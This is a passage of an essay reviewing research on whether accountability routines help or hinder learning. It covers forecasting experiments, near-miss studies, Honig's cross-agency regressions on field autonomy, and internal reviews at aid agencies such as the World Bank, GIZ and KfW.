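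When a superior judges how a decision was made, careful thinking protects the person who made it, even if the result is unlucky. An engineer whose superior will review how she chose a drilling site therefore has a reason to consider the evidence against her choice.

A typical quarterly report to a donor does badly on all three counts, because it describes work that staff have already done, addresses a reader whose wishes they know, and reports results. On this reasoning, such reports are unlikely to produce much self-criticism. A review before drilling begins, by an outsider with no stake in the design, should produce more.

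### Judged on the process or on the results

Many psychologists concluded from these experiments that process accountability is better than outcome accountability. Earlier studies had linked outcome accountability to continued investment in failing projects, less complex thinking and less attention to the task. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that most of those studies lasted one session and used stable tasks in which following best practice reliably worked. They expected people judged on results to experiment more in a changing environment and eventually do better. They cite a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

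Their own experiment lasted ten months and was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The 1,850 participants each answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts at any time before the answer was known.

Everyone in the main experiment had the same 90 minutes of training in forecasting methods. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group answered only for accuracy. The process group received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of the score was based on their behaviour, such as how often they updated forecasts and linked to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The hybrid group answered equally for accuracy and process.

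The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows the error of each group's averaged forecasts and how often the group's written reasoning persuaded a reader to change a forecast.

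| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group's advantage over the process group was fairly small (0.23 standard deviations). Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. This looks like learning, which would not have shown up in a one-hour experiment.

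The process group's weak result is odd, because forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in every group. Perhaps careful people both use the methods and forecast well, but rewarding the methods doesn't make anyone careful. The weak result also resembles the shift towards measured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Simple gaming doesn't fully explain it, though, because the forecasters didn't know exactly which behaviours counted towards the score.

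The groups also received different feedback. Forecasters who answered for accuracy saw their accuracy scores about three times a month, whenever a question closed. The process group learned the outcomes but did not get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Some of the benefit may therefore come from frequent numerical feedback, which an organisation could provide without judging anyone on it. Among people working alone, the process group also kept a smaller share of its members (78% against 86%), and those who left may not have been typical.

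The process group was better at passing on what it knew. Its explanations changed readers' minds more often, and 85% of all the changes readers made after reading an explanation improved their forecasts. An organisation needs some members to work things out and the rest to hear about it, so Chang and colleagues have a reasonable case for the hybrid. The hybrid group's averaged forecasts were slightly worse than the outcome group's, but its individual members were about as accurate and wrote more persuasive explanations.

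Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. Accountable forecasters scored 0.28 and unaccountable ones 0.41 (lower is better), which would be a large benefit. But the researchers warn that the participants were not well matched, and the unaccountable group received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training doesn't seem to explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones. The lack of feedback could explain it, so the whole gap should not be attributed to accountability.

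### Near-misses that feel like successes

Forecasters can learn from results because a bad forecast usually gets a bad score within months. Results are a less reliable guide in dangerous work. If a shortcut causes a disaster once in 200 uses, someone who takes it 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing a disaster. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, call a good result from a bad process a spurious success, and argue that these successes make learning harder.

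In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that people count a near-miss as a success and then feel safer. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same data on failures but included a paragraph about near-misses for only some of them.

A lucky escape can justify feeling slightly safer. Suppose an oil-rig manager thinks the chance that a storm will wreck the rig is either 5% or 20%, and considers the two equally likely, so her estimate is 12.5%. If the rig survives a storm, the lower figure becomes a little more plausible, and her estimate should fall to about 11.9%. If she already knew the risk from good records, her estimate should hardly change. The mistake is to treat one escape as proof that the rig can withstand storms.

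Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards including a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. Their main finding was that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). They use the term "near-miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute heroic rescues. By that definition, a nurse who rereads the label and puts the vial back has not had a near-miss, because her check worked. Their results apply better to a nurse who gives the wrong drug to a patient who happens to tolerate it.

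Someone who works alone, with no superior to fear and no report to write, can still take the wrong lesson from a near-miss. So if an organisation ignores its near-misses, that isn't enough to show that its reporting system is to blame, because it might have ignored them anyway.

Experience does not seem to eliminate outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports a study in which 60 pilots with instrument qualifications each considered four flying scenarios. Even the experts, who had over 2,000 hours in command, were susceptible. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes similar research on close calls.

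But complacency isn't inevitable. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. They did not find a "cry wolf" effect after the false alarm. Dillon's explanation is that the kind of near-miss matters.

The kind of accountability may matter as well. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people who answered for their decision process with people who answered only for results. The process group distinguished more between winning clearly and winning after nearly losing. People judged only on results were more inclined to treat the two wins alike, a habit that makes it easy to learn nothing from near-misses. Outcome accountability therefore looks like a good choice for tasks in which mistakes soon show up in the results, but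 a poor one for tasks in which they seldom do.

A compulsory review might help if it includes the days when nothing went wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied soldiers who did a series of navigation exercises. Those who reviewed both their successes and failures after each day's training improved significantly more than those who reviewed only their failures. Both groups had reviews, so the study can't show that reviews are better than none.

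Dahlin and colleagues cite another experiment, by Ellis, Mendel and Nir, in which after-event reviews helped people who had failed at a task see their own part in the failure. Those who recognised their part more also improved more. Accountability discouraged similar self-focused thinking in Morris and Moore's pilots, so a fixed procedure can evidently encourage such thinking as well as suppress it. The difference may depend on whether people expect the review to help them or to be used against them, but these experiments did not compare the two directly.

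### Individuals, short tasks and mild sanctions

Almost all of these experiments measure what individuals think or do. An organisation can do better than its members, for example when one pilot spots what another missed, but it can also do worse. Dahlin and colleagues describe slow-learning teams whose members did not mention errors because they assumed, often wrongly, that everyone else already knew about them. An experiment on people working alone would not detect this. Chang and colleagues come closest to studying the problem, because they measured whether one person's reasoning improved another's forecast, but none of their forecasters had to persuade a donor to rewrite a contract.

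A single session may exaggerate the harm, since people may relax once they learn that their boss is fair. It may also understate it if people become more guarded after seeing a colleague punished. In the forecasting tournament, effects built up over months, but participants got far more feedback than most jobs provide.

The sanctions were also mild, since a student who crashes a simulator doesn't lose a licence or a salary. A review by Dahlin and colleagues discusses a laboratory study by Zhao in which negative emotions were associated with more motivation to learn, the opposite of what most researchers would predict. Zhao suggested that such emotions affect learning only above a fairly high threshold. If a little fear helps learning slightly but a lot hurts it, the effect on a pilot whose career is at stake could even be the opposite of what experiments with mild sanctions find. However,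 stricter supervision doesn't always silence people. The same review cites a study of 33 organisations in which employees were more likely to report accidents when their supervisors enforced safety policies.

We can also learn very little about rigidity itself from these experiments. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly loose form of process accountability, in which forecasters could apply the guidelines as they saw fit, and warned that a different version might have produced different results. They did not test a strict checklist or vary how long it took to change the guidelines, although that delay may matter most to an engineer whose plan has already turned out to be wrong.

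## Statistical comparisons across projects and firms

In comparisons of real projects and firms, unlike in experiments, real money and careers are at stake, but organisations are not randomly assigned to strict or lenient overseers.

Honig (2014), in *Navigation by Judgment*, assembled evaluations of over 14,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 178 countries over 50 years. Honig says an agency navigates by judgment when it relies on what its field staff see and decide, and by measurement when it manages its projects by output targets, such as miles of road built or people trained. Drawing on Aghion and Tirole's argument that people don't gather information they can't use, he expected judgment to do better relative to measurement where plans go out of date quickly.

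### Success, autonomy and unpredictability

The version Honig published in 2019 uses the 9,312 projects from 1994 onwards, because his index of unpredictability starts that year. Project staff, the agency's own evaluation department or an outside evaluator rated each project from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). The rating is meant to reflect the project's relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact, and the average is 4.3.

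Honig had no direct record of how much freedom each agency gave its field staff, so he built a substitute from surveys that followed the 2005 Paris Declaration, an international agreement on making aid more effective. Two of his five indicators reflect how secure an agency is at home: whether it can buy goods from any country rather than only its own, and whether it pays out what it promised. The other three measure how far it lets recipient governments run projects through their own accounting and purchasing systems and without separate units required by donors. He averaged the five into a score between 0 and 1.

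The score measures accountability routines only indirectly. It does not cover how many indicators a project has, how long a change takes to approve, or what happens to staff who miss a target. Honig assumes that an agency with reason to fear its parliament will tightly control both recipient governments and its own staff. As a check, he asked 28 aid experts to what extent each agency's local office could make important decisions, and their answers correlated with his score at 0.73.

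Honig measured unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 to 25 and combines measures of security, governance, and economic and social development. Armenia scored 7 in 2014 and Nigeria 17. Fragility isn't quite the same as unpredictability, since a ministry can consistently perform badly. When he used indices of violence and corruption instead, the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

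### What the regression compares

A 4 from the World Bank may not mean the same as a 4 from Germany's development bank, so Honig never compares the two directly. He measures how far each agency's ratings fall as it moves from stable to fragile countries, and then whether they fall less for agencies with more autonomy. His basic estimate is

rating = the agency's usual level − 0.170 × F + 0.205 × F × A

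where F is the country's fragility and A is the agency's autonomy score. One extra point of fragility therefore changes the expected rating by −0.170 + 0.205A. The European Commission has the lowest autonomy score in the data, 0.56, and loses about 0.055 per point. DFID, which was then Britain's aid ministry, has the highest score, 0.80, and loses about 0.006. Over the ten points between Armenia and Nigeria, the Commission's expected rating drops by 0.55 and DFID's by 0.06.

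A drop of 0.55 is sizeable, at about half a standard deviation, but it comes from the two extremes. An agency with the average score of 0.66 would lose about 0.35. The whole model explains only 10% of the variation in ratings. When Honig also removes the average differences between countries and between sectors, the estimate falls from 0.205 to 0.107 and is significant only at the 10% level.

He found that DFID's ratings fell less than the Commission's as conditions got worse, but he also can't say whether DFID's projects were better in either kind of country.

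### Nine agencies, one of them unusual

Although the data cover 9,312 projects, they provide limited evidence about autonomy, which varies only between agencies. There are nine agencies, two of which share Germany's score. The last column of the table shows how much each agency's ratings change over ten points of fragility when Honig analyses that agency alone.

| Agency | Projects | Autonomy score | Change in rating (standard deviations) |
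|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 586 | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria) | 538 | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| World Bank | 3,531 | 0.61 | −0.37 |
| GiZ (German technical cooperation) | 108 | 0.67 | −0.53 |
| KfW (German development bank) | 1,052 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| JICA (Japan) | 672 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 999 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| IFAD (agricultural development) | 31 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
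| DFID (Britain) | 1,795 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The pattern is inconsistent. The Commission has the least autonomy but holds up better than five of the others, while the Asian Development Bank has slightly more autonomy than average and does worst. Honig ran a similar check on the nine agencies alone and found the relationship he expected, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.4 with DFID and about −0.1, or practically zero, without it. This calculation is crude because it counts IFAD's 31 projects as heavily as the World Bank's 3,531. The main regression gives more weight to agencies with more projects, and Honig reported in 2014 that its result holds when any one agency is left out. Even so, a good part of the evidence that autonomy helps in fragile countries comes from DFID's success in them.

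The strictest agencies are also missing from the data, which include none of the ten lowest scorers among the 33 donors that Honig ranked. USAID, then the main American aid agency, came 30th and gave its projects no overall rating. Honig suspects that insecure agencies are less willing to collect or publish information about their failures.

### Tasks whose results are hard to verify

Honig's second prediction is that judgment matters more when results are harder to check. An agency can inspect a power line and pay the contractor for it, but it can't easily tell from a distance whether a ministry has become better at planning.

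To test this, Honig compared infrastructure and other easily observed services with related policy and administration work. He found a clear relationship between autonomy and success in the policy and administration work, but none in the easily observed services. He concluded from this that autonomy helps most where the setting is unpredictable and the results are hard to verify.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Some of the hard-to-verify groups are small: 39 projects in transport policy, 55 in agricultural policy and 160 in social services. The transport estimate implies, implausibly, that an agency as autonomous as DFID would have ratings more than three points higher on the six-point scale in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia. A larger group of 1,530 administrative projects gives a more plausible estimate, close to the one for all projects.

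Honig also tested both kinds of task together in the full data. The extra benefit of autonomy in fragile countries was 0.036 for hard-to-verify tasks and 0.072 for easily verified ones, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.30. The data therefore can't show that autonomy matters less for easily verified tasks such as building roads and power lines. It may matter less, and the theory is sensible, but the evidence for the prediction about unpredictable settings is considerably stronger.

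### Two projects in South African towns

The regressions contain no logframes, targets or field reports, so Honig also carried out eight case studies of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa. In one pair, both agencies hired contractors in the mid-2000s to help South African municipalities with accounting, billing and debt. South Africa was fairly predictable, so on Honig's theory judgment should not have had a large advantage there.

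USAID's contractors began by running training sessions. A trainer arrived on an agreed day, taught in a conference room, and recorded how many people came. USAID had considered placing advisers inside the municipalities but initially decided against it, partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently. DFID did place advisers there, typically for two or three years, and let them set the goals they reported on.

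People who worked on the USAID project told Honig that the training achieved very little. One said the team clearly sensed that it was failing, but the team still had attendance targets to meet. Michelle Layte, who ran the project towards the end, said that the indicators had been easier to count but did not measure impact. DFID's advisers often changed how a municipality worked, but Honig cautions that their project was not an overwhelming success.

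This is close to the critics' description of a blocked routine. Staff noticed and understood the problem, but the targets kept them from changing the project. However, an adviser who lives in a town for two years might well achieve more than a visiting trainer under any reporting system. Honig would presumably answer that the need for measurable results helped to rule out the advisers.

USAID eventually placed some advisers in municipalities, by some accounts because South African officials had seen DFID's results and pressed for the change. The project did learn, but late and from outside. The new advisers then had to report on meetings held and guidelines drafted.

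Honig describes a case in Liberia in which DFID was helping the health ministry set up a financial management office. DFID staff realised that the office was failing before there were any figures to show it. A quarterly indicator would have shown the problem later, if at all. The staff decided that the wrong people were in charge and arranged to replace them, and the office later won praise for its professionalism.

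*Managing Better* (Honig, 2020) describes DFID's "Smart Rules", a reform that gave field staff more flexibility to make decisions. DFID paired the reform with a new post, the Senior Responsible Officer. Honig thinks the officers acted cautiously to limit their personal risk, and that much of the reform's benefit was lost. This is an impression from conversations, not a measured result, but it suggests that removing a fixed plan achieves little if the threat of personal blame increases at the same time.

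### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that agencies largely rated their own projects. Honig answers part of this well. He compares each agency only with itself, so an agency that rates all its projects generously doesn't distort the result. Controlling for who did the rating hardly changes the estimate (0.199 instead of 0.205). He also read the archived files of about a dozen World Bank projects and rated them himself, without knowing which had officially succeeded. His ratings were never more than one point from the official ones, although one point is a wide margin when the effect is half a point.

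Honig identifies another kind of bias that is harder to exclude. Autonomous agencies may give staff more leeway in judging their own projects, and staff may use that leeway most in fragile countries, where few people can check. DFID's ratings would then stay level even if its projects got worse. Estimating the effect separately for projects that outsiders had evaluated would test this directly, but Honig reports only the controls.

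He has stronger evidence against the suggestion that autonomous agencies pick easier work. He counted each agency's projects in every country, sector and year, over 900,000 combinations in all, and found no sign that autonomous agencies favoured or avoided fragile countries.

Autonomy could also be a proxy for general donor quality. Honig tested this by replacing his score with two published indices of donor quality, and neither produced the same pattern, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But no index covers everything that set DFID apart. It also had a more secure budget and staff who were unusually satisfied with their jobs. Researchers can't fully separate these influences without random assignment, or an agency whose autonomy changed sharply while the rest of it stayed the same.

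Honig doesn't measure learning, so his results can't settle whether accountability routines suppress it. A project may succeed without any learning because its staff had a good plan from the start, and a failed project may teach an agency something that improves later ones. Learning should appear as a change over time, but his autonomy scores are fixed for each agency, and some of his checks remove each agency's changes from year to year.

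One result bears more directly on organisational learning. Honig was able to determine roughly where six agencies had offices. Having an office in the country was associated with better projects for more autonomous agencies, but not for agencies in general. This is what one would expect if local staff gather useful knowledge only when they can act on it. Honig acknowledges that the records of when offices opened and closed are messy.

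Honig has since said more plainly, "Judgment fails. All the time." He thinks the fair comparison is between fallible judgment and fallible control, and that tight control can work well where results are easy to measure accurately. One World Bank executive director told him that targets didn't produce what he wanted, but he had no other way to steer.

### When outsiders can demand the files

Honig's work on autonomy is about control from above. In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2022) studied scrutiny from outside, through policies that let people request an aid agency's documents. They analysed about 20,000 projects that 12 agencies financed in 183 countries.

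Honig, Lall and Parks found that adopting an access-to-information policy was associated with better project results only if people whose requests were refused could appeal to an independent body. They also found signs that staff changed their behaviour in anticipation of appeals. The benefit was larger where local people could organise more easily and where other oversight of the project was weak.

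One explanation, based on the earlier reporting model, is that an agency able to refuse any awkward request keeps the chance of discovery close to zero, and an independent appeal raises that chance.

This is fairly good evidence for the defenders, and it doesn't contradict the work on autonomy. A rule that staff must hand over documents is fixed in advance and hard to evade, but unlike an attendance target, it leaves them free to change the project. The study does share some weaknesses with the earlier ones. Agencies chose whether to adopt an appeals process, and may have adopted other reforms at the same time. The study also measures project results rather than learning.

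### Patents and rocket launches

Some evidence from private companies also suggests that freedom helps when conditions change. Honig cites research by Aghion and colleagues that also measured performance, in firms in 11 countries during the recession that began in 2008. In the hardest-hit industries, firms that gave their local plant managers more control did better than centralised ones.

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, came closer to measuring what firms learn. They followed paint and photography companies over 20 years and recorded their certifications under ISO 9000, a family of quality standards. Certification is a fairly rigid accountability routine, because a company has to document its processes and satisfy an outside auditor that staff follow them. Benner and Tushman then used the citations in each company's patents to judge how far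 its new inventions built on its existing knowledge.

In both industries, companies with more process management produced more inventions based on familiar knowledge, and these made up a larger share of all their inventions. Process management seems to have encouraged something like single-loop learning, in which a firm gets better at what it already does. A larger share doesn't prove that companies explored less in absolute terms, though Benner and Tushman think that familiar work crowded out the rest. How much this matters depends on the industry, since refining film chemistry was sensible for a photography company until customers moved to digital cameras.

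Companies also chose whether to seek certification. A company that had already decided to refine its existing products would have had more reason to seek it, and its patents would have drawn more on familiar knowledge even without it. Patents are also an imperfect record of what firms learn, because firms don't patent everything and patent examiners add many of the citations.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how past failures and past successes affected the later performance of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. The organisations learned more from failures, and what they learned from them faded more slowly. Madsen and Desai did not compare strict overseers with lenient ones, so their results do not show how accountability affects learning. But the results do suggest that a routine leading people to hide failures would deprive an organisation of its most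 useful experience.

Studies of this kind have to avoid mistaking chance for learning. Suppose a rocket maker has 10 failures in 100 launches, purely by chance, and 8 of them happen in the first 50. Its failure rate drops from 16% in the first half to 4% in the second, so it appears to have learned from its early failures even though it was just unlucky at the start.

The finding is also difficult to apply to a hospital or an aid agency. An exploded rocket is hard to hide, so the launch organisations had little opportunity to conceal their failures in the way a nurse can conceal a near-miss. A failed launch also usually leads to a formal investigation, while a successful one may get much less attention. Organisations may therefore have learned more from failure partly because a compulsory routine made them look for the cause.

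## Interviews and internal reviews in aid agencies

Honig's statistics measure project outcomes, but they can't show what happens to bad news on its way from a field office to a ministry. Aid agency staff see this happen, and several researchers have asked them about it. Some agencies have also reviewed their own reporting systems.

### How results reporting became standard

Consultants designed the logframe for USAID around 1970, and other donors gradually adopted it. Results-based management followed in the 1990s, when governments were borrowing management methods from private companies. Donors introduced it partly in response to complaints about poor management and corruption. Many evaluators welcomed the change because they expected agencies to learn more if they measured outcomes instead of money spent and goods delivered.

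In *Lessons for development research beyond results reporting*, Vähämäki, Hilgert and colleagues describe the intended cycle, in which an agency plans a project, carries it out, measures the results and uses them to plan the next one. They write that virtually all aid organisations now use this system, from Norway's aid agency to the United Nations. By 2018, Vähämäki and Verger had four years of evaluations of such systems to review in *Learning from Results-Based Management evaluations and reviews*.

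### Four positions on accountability and learning

Aid agencies usually say that evaluation has a dual purpose, accountability and learning. In 2022 Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill sorted the literature on this claim into four positions:

- Complementary: accountability and learning support each other.
- Reconcilable: there is a tension between them, but it can be resolved.
- Trade-off: more of one tends to mean less of the other.
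- Irreconcilable: the two contradict each other.

These are ideal types, so a real writer may not fit any of them exactly. An exchange in the journal *Evaluation* shows this in practice.

In *What have we learned here?*, Kogen (2018) questioned whether accountability and learning, as donors currently practise them, can improve aid. She saw the growing emphasis on accountability as a defensive reaction to public doubts about aid, and thought it had led evaluators to ask whether a project worked but neglect how and why. For example, an evaluator of the hand-pump project might report that 160 of 200 pumps worked without finding out why some villages kept theirs going. Kogen wanted evaluators to examine how projects are designed and carried out, and to help develop theories of social change, such as theories about gender-based violence.

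Picciotto (2018), in *Accountability and learning in development evaluation*, accepted most of her diagnosis but disagreed about the cause. He argued that accountability and learning complement each other, and that evaluators could address her concerns by properly using criteria they already agreed on.

Picciotto clearly sees accountability and learning as complementary. Kogen is harder to place. She wanted to restore learning to a privileged position, which suggests a trade-off, but her objection to merging the two roles also brings her fairly close to the view that they are irreconcilable.

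They mainly disagree about whether the fault lies in accountability itself or in the way agencies practise it. Picciotto's position is difficult to test, because whenever an evaluation teaches nobody anything, a defender can say that the evaluators misused the criteria. A good argument for his position, though, is that evaluations are of little use for learning unless they also give a truthful account of results. *Independence*, a note from the Norwegian aid agency Norad, attributes this argument to others in the debate.

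### Who learns from an evaluation

The 2022 article draws on a longer study, *Confronting the Contradiction* (Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill 2017), which covers 40 years of aid evaluation in Sweden and Norway. The researchers interviewed senior evaluation managers, read old manuals and newsletters, and analysed 20 evaluation reports. According to EBA's two-page brief of the same title, they first hypothesised that accountability and learning are incompatible, then reached the milder conclusion that pursuing both involves trade-offs. However, they also wrote that accountability crowds learning out.

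The 20 reports were good at establishing what had happened and who deserved praise or blame. Their recommendations were weaker and often only loosely based on the analysis. Most of the recommendations ignored important local circumstances, even when the same report had stressed them a few chapters earlier.

According to the interviews, consultants, evaluation managers and programme officers often learned from evaluations they worked on, which Reinertsen and colleagues call "sideways learning". One informant called lessons that reach the whole organisation "big learning". The central evaluation units had tried for decades to achieve this through newsletters, annual reports, databases and follow-up plans, but without much success, and few people had time to read the reports.

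Part of the problem is that the outside consultants who learned the most were not responsible for applying the lessons. A consultant might spend six weeks finding out why the seals on hand pumps wear out, then move on to another contract, leaving the agency with only a report.

Accountability may not be the reason so few people read evaluation reports. People generally learn more from carrying out an inquiry than from reading about one, so a report written purely for learning might also go unread. Jörg Faust of DEval, Germany's aid evaluation institute, says in GIZ's *‘It’s all about results’* that learning often happens during an evaluation, and he considers accountability one of evaluation's proper functions. But agencies hire outside evaluators largely because taxpayers and politicians trust them more than the agency's own staff. Accountability therefore influences who learns, even if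 it doesn't explain why the reports go unread.

In an article for FUF, a Swedish development forum, the three researchers also blame the formal system in which managers reply in writing to each recommendation, usually with an action plan. They say such replies improve transparency but don't encourage people to take risks or be open. Yet they also suggest that the people who will use an evaluation should write its recommendations and then answer for carrying them out. That would be another accountability routine, and the people who have to act on the lessons would be the ones drawing them.

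### A coherent story for the German ministry

In Sweden and Norway, the lessons mostly failed to spread. In Germany, staff described holding information back.

Esser and Janus (2023), in *How are accountability and organisational learning related?*, studied GIZ, which carries out most of Germany's technical aid, and KfW, the country's development bank. They drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre, where people perform frontstage for an audience and prepare backstage, where the audience can't see them. For GIZ and KfW, the audience was the development ministry, which expected a coherent story about messy work.

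Their German-language version, *Wie bedingen sich Rechenschaftslegung und organisationales Lernen in der deutschen Entwicklungszusammenarbeit?* (2024), gives more detail about the 15 interviews. Staff said they had to promise results in advance, and that existing report formats couldn't capture the complexity of their work. They filtered information before passing it up their own organisation, which one called the "internal washing machine". Another joked about the myth that the organisation makes no mistakes and never apologises.

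The ministry seems to have had little chance of seeing what happened inside the agencies, which corresponds to a low chance of discovery in the earlier reporting model. GIZ and KfW receive their ministry funding without public tenders, and GIZ's contracts with the ministry are secret.

Several interviewees suspected that the ministry was dissatisfied with the information it received and demanding more because it didn't trust them. If so, staff hide problems because reporting is strict, and the ministry makes reporting stricter because it suspects they are hiding problems. Cutting the number of indicators might not restore trust, since staff would still have a reputation and a budget to protect.

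Esser and Janus conclude that accountability and learning had become separate activities. The agencies learned mainly how to satisfy the ministry, which Argyris would not count as organisational learning. The finding also fits Kogen's complaint, which they quote, that accountability merely gives donors and practitioners the legitimacy to carry on as before.

They trace the staging to the hierarchical system, each organisation's own interests, and a professional norm that nobody should endanger the future of aid. Only the hierarchical system is closely related to reporting requirements. The OECD's 2021 review of German aid, an outside assessment, reached a compatible but much milder conclusion. It found that Germany used information about results for accountability and communication, but not yet enough for strategy and learning.

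Charities can hide bad news too. *Cultures of Evaluation*, an insider's account, describes a study, which its author helped commission, of what had happened to one charity's evaluations of its emergency work. Staff had shelved or suppressed a significant number of them, and only a few people were allowed to see one particularly damning report. In another case, a local partner misread the counting rules, and a programme's reported number of beneficiaries rose from hundreds to a few million. The false figure passed several checks and reached the annual report. The account relies on the author's own experience and names no organisations, so its examples show that such things happen but not how often.

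### The World Bank reviews its own reports

The most thorough internal review is the World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016). The bank's Independent Evaluation Group interviewed 110 managers and staff and 14 people at partner agencies. It also held workshops and analysed project data.

When a World Bank project closes, its team writes a report and rates the results against the objectives set at the start. The evaluation group checks the rating and may lower it. Managers track how often the two ratings differ, so staff have a strong reason to argue about the rating.

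The evaluators concluded that accountability had taken priority over learning. Teams mostly complied with the rules, but they wrote with a "compliance mindset" that discouraged candour. Many of the recorded lessons were too general to use, and hardly anyone except the evaluators searched the reports for knowledge. Weak evidence contributed to 70% of the lowered ratings, so the system sometimes failed at accountability as well.

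Other findings support the defenders. A struggling project could recover when staff raised a warning early and managers acted on it. Staff also valued impact evaluations, which try to measure what difference a project made. These are optional, and teams do them when they want to learn something. They can be as demanding as any compulsory report, so staff don't seem to object to rigour itself.

The evaluators blamed incentives more than reporting forms. Besides the focus on ratings, they found that managers often paid more attention to the volume of business than to results. German interviewees described a similar pressure to spend budgets on time, and said that GIZ earned more from larger projects. These incentives are a rival explanation for the lack of learning, because a manager who has to spend a budget by December has little time to consider doubts about a project, whatever the reporting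 form looks like.

The World Bank's managers largely agreed with the recommendations but doubted that one document could serve accountability and learning equally well. They said the evaluators had not sufficiently considered that staff also learn from peer reviews, field-visit notes and discussions. They added that the evaluation group's own checks affected how candid staff were. The evaluators were in an awkward position because they had helped to design the system they were reviewing, and they accepted a share of the responsibility.

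The managers' reply also shows that rigidity can have different sources. At the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, projects couldn't change their plans or targets after board approval. The only exception was a new procedure for fragile and conflict-affected countries, which allowed projects to change targets for up to a year after approval. The World Bank's own lending rules permitted changes, and managers had simplified the procedure. But the evaluators found that bank and client procedures still delayed changes, and the managers admitted that a rigid way of judging projects against their objectives had discouraged risk-taking. Simplifying the procedure for changing a plan may achieve little if staff still expect a poor rating for changing it.

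The World Bank Group's insurance agency, MIGA, did find its self-evaluations useful for learning, and used them to teach new staff how a project develops from first assessment to final results. This is the agency's own account, but it suggests that a compulsory report can teach people something if somebody discusses it with them.

### Plans that are allowed to change

Adaptive management is a response to these complaints. A project keeps its overall goal but changes its methods as staff learn more. In problem-driven iterative adaptation, an approach developed by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, local officials and staff start by agreeing on a problem instead of a solution. They then try small remedies, review them often, and keep the ones that work.

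In the invented water project, the goal of reducing illness would stay in the logframe, but the promise of 200 pumps would become provisional. The charity might install 50, check them after six months, and decide with the donor what to do next. The logframe would also include an indicator for the assumption about spare parts and a date for checking it. The charity could move money between budget lines, up to an agreed limit.

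The charity's staff would still answer for the money. Auditors would check the invoices, and at each review the charity would have to explain what it had found and why it had changed the plan. The donor could refuse the next payment. This is still accountability in Bovens's sense, but it emphasises how the charity makes decisions more than whether it meets its original targets.

However, adapting can delay clean water for many people. If a fifth of the pumps fail, installing only 50 at first leaves 10 idle instead of 40, which spares 7,500 people a broken pump. But the other 150 villages wait six months, and 120 of them would have had a working pump, so 30,000 people get clean water six months late. On these figures, the pause is worthwhile only if the extra broken pumps would otherwise have stayed idle for about two years. The charity could avoid much of the delay by continuing to install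 pumps while it checks the first ones, but it would then repeat more of its mistakes.

Success is also hard to define when the targets can move. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig, 2020) argues that relying on field staff requires very different ways to measure success and hold people accountable, and recommends it only where appropriate. The World Bank's managers suggested that evaluators could judge pilot projects by how valid and relevant their lessons are, instead of by their intended outcomes. That would make it safer to admit failure, but it would also reward people for writing good lessons. In the forecasting tournament, people judged on process wrote the most persuasive explanations but made slightly worse forecasts.

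The evidence that adaptive management works is still thin. Much of it comes from accounts of individual programmes, often written by people who ran or funded them, with no comparison to a similar project run under a fixed plan. Honig's account of DFID's Smart Rules suggests that adaptive management is also difficult to put into practice, and in 2016 the World Bank's evaluators wrote that it had not become established at the Bank.

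### Is results reporting worth its cost?

As donors cut their aid budgets in 2025 and 2026, the burden of reporting became harder to ignore. *Cultures of Evaluation* describes one large charity where the monitoring staff in each country office spent at least two months of the working year collecting annual results, in addition to the work done at head office.

Interviews with 15 development organisations in *No need to wait for reporting* (Vähämäki, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) suggested that staff learned mostly while planning projects, not after reporting results. To plan a project, they had to work out how its activities would lead to the result they wanted, so they looked for evidence and argued about assumptions. When reporting, they filled in rigid templates and checked often incomplete data.

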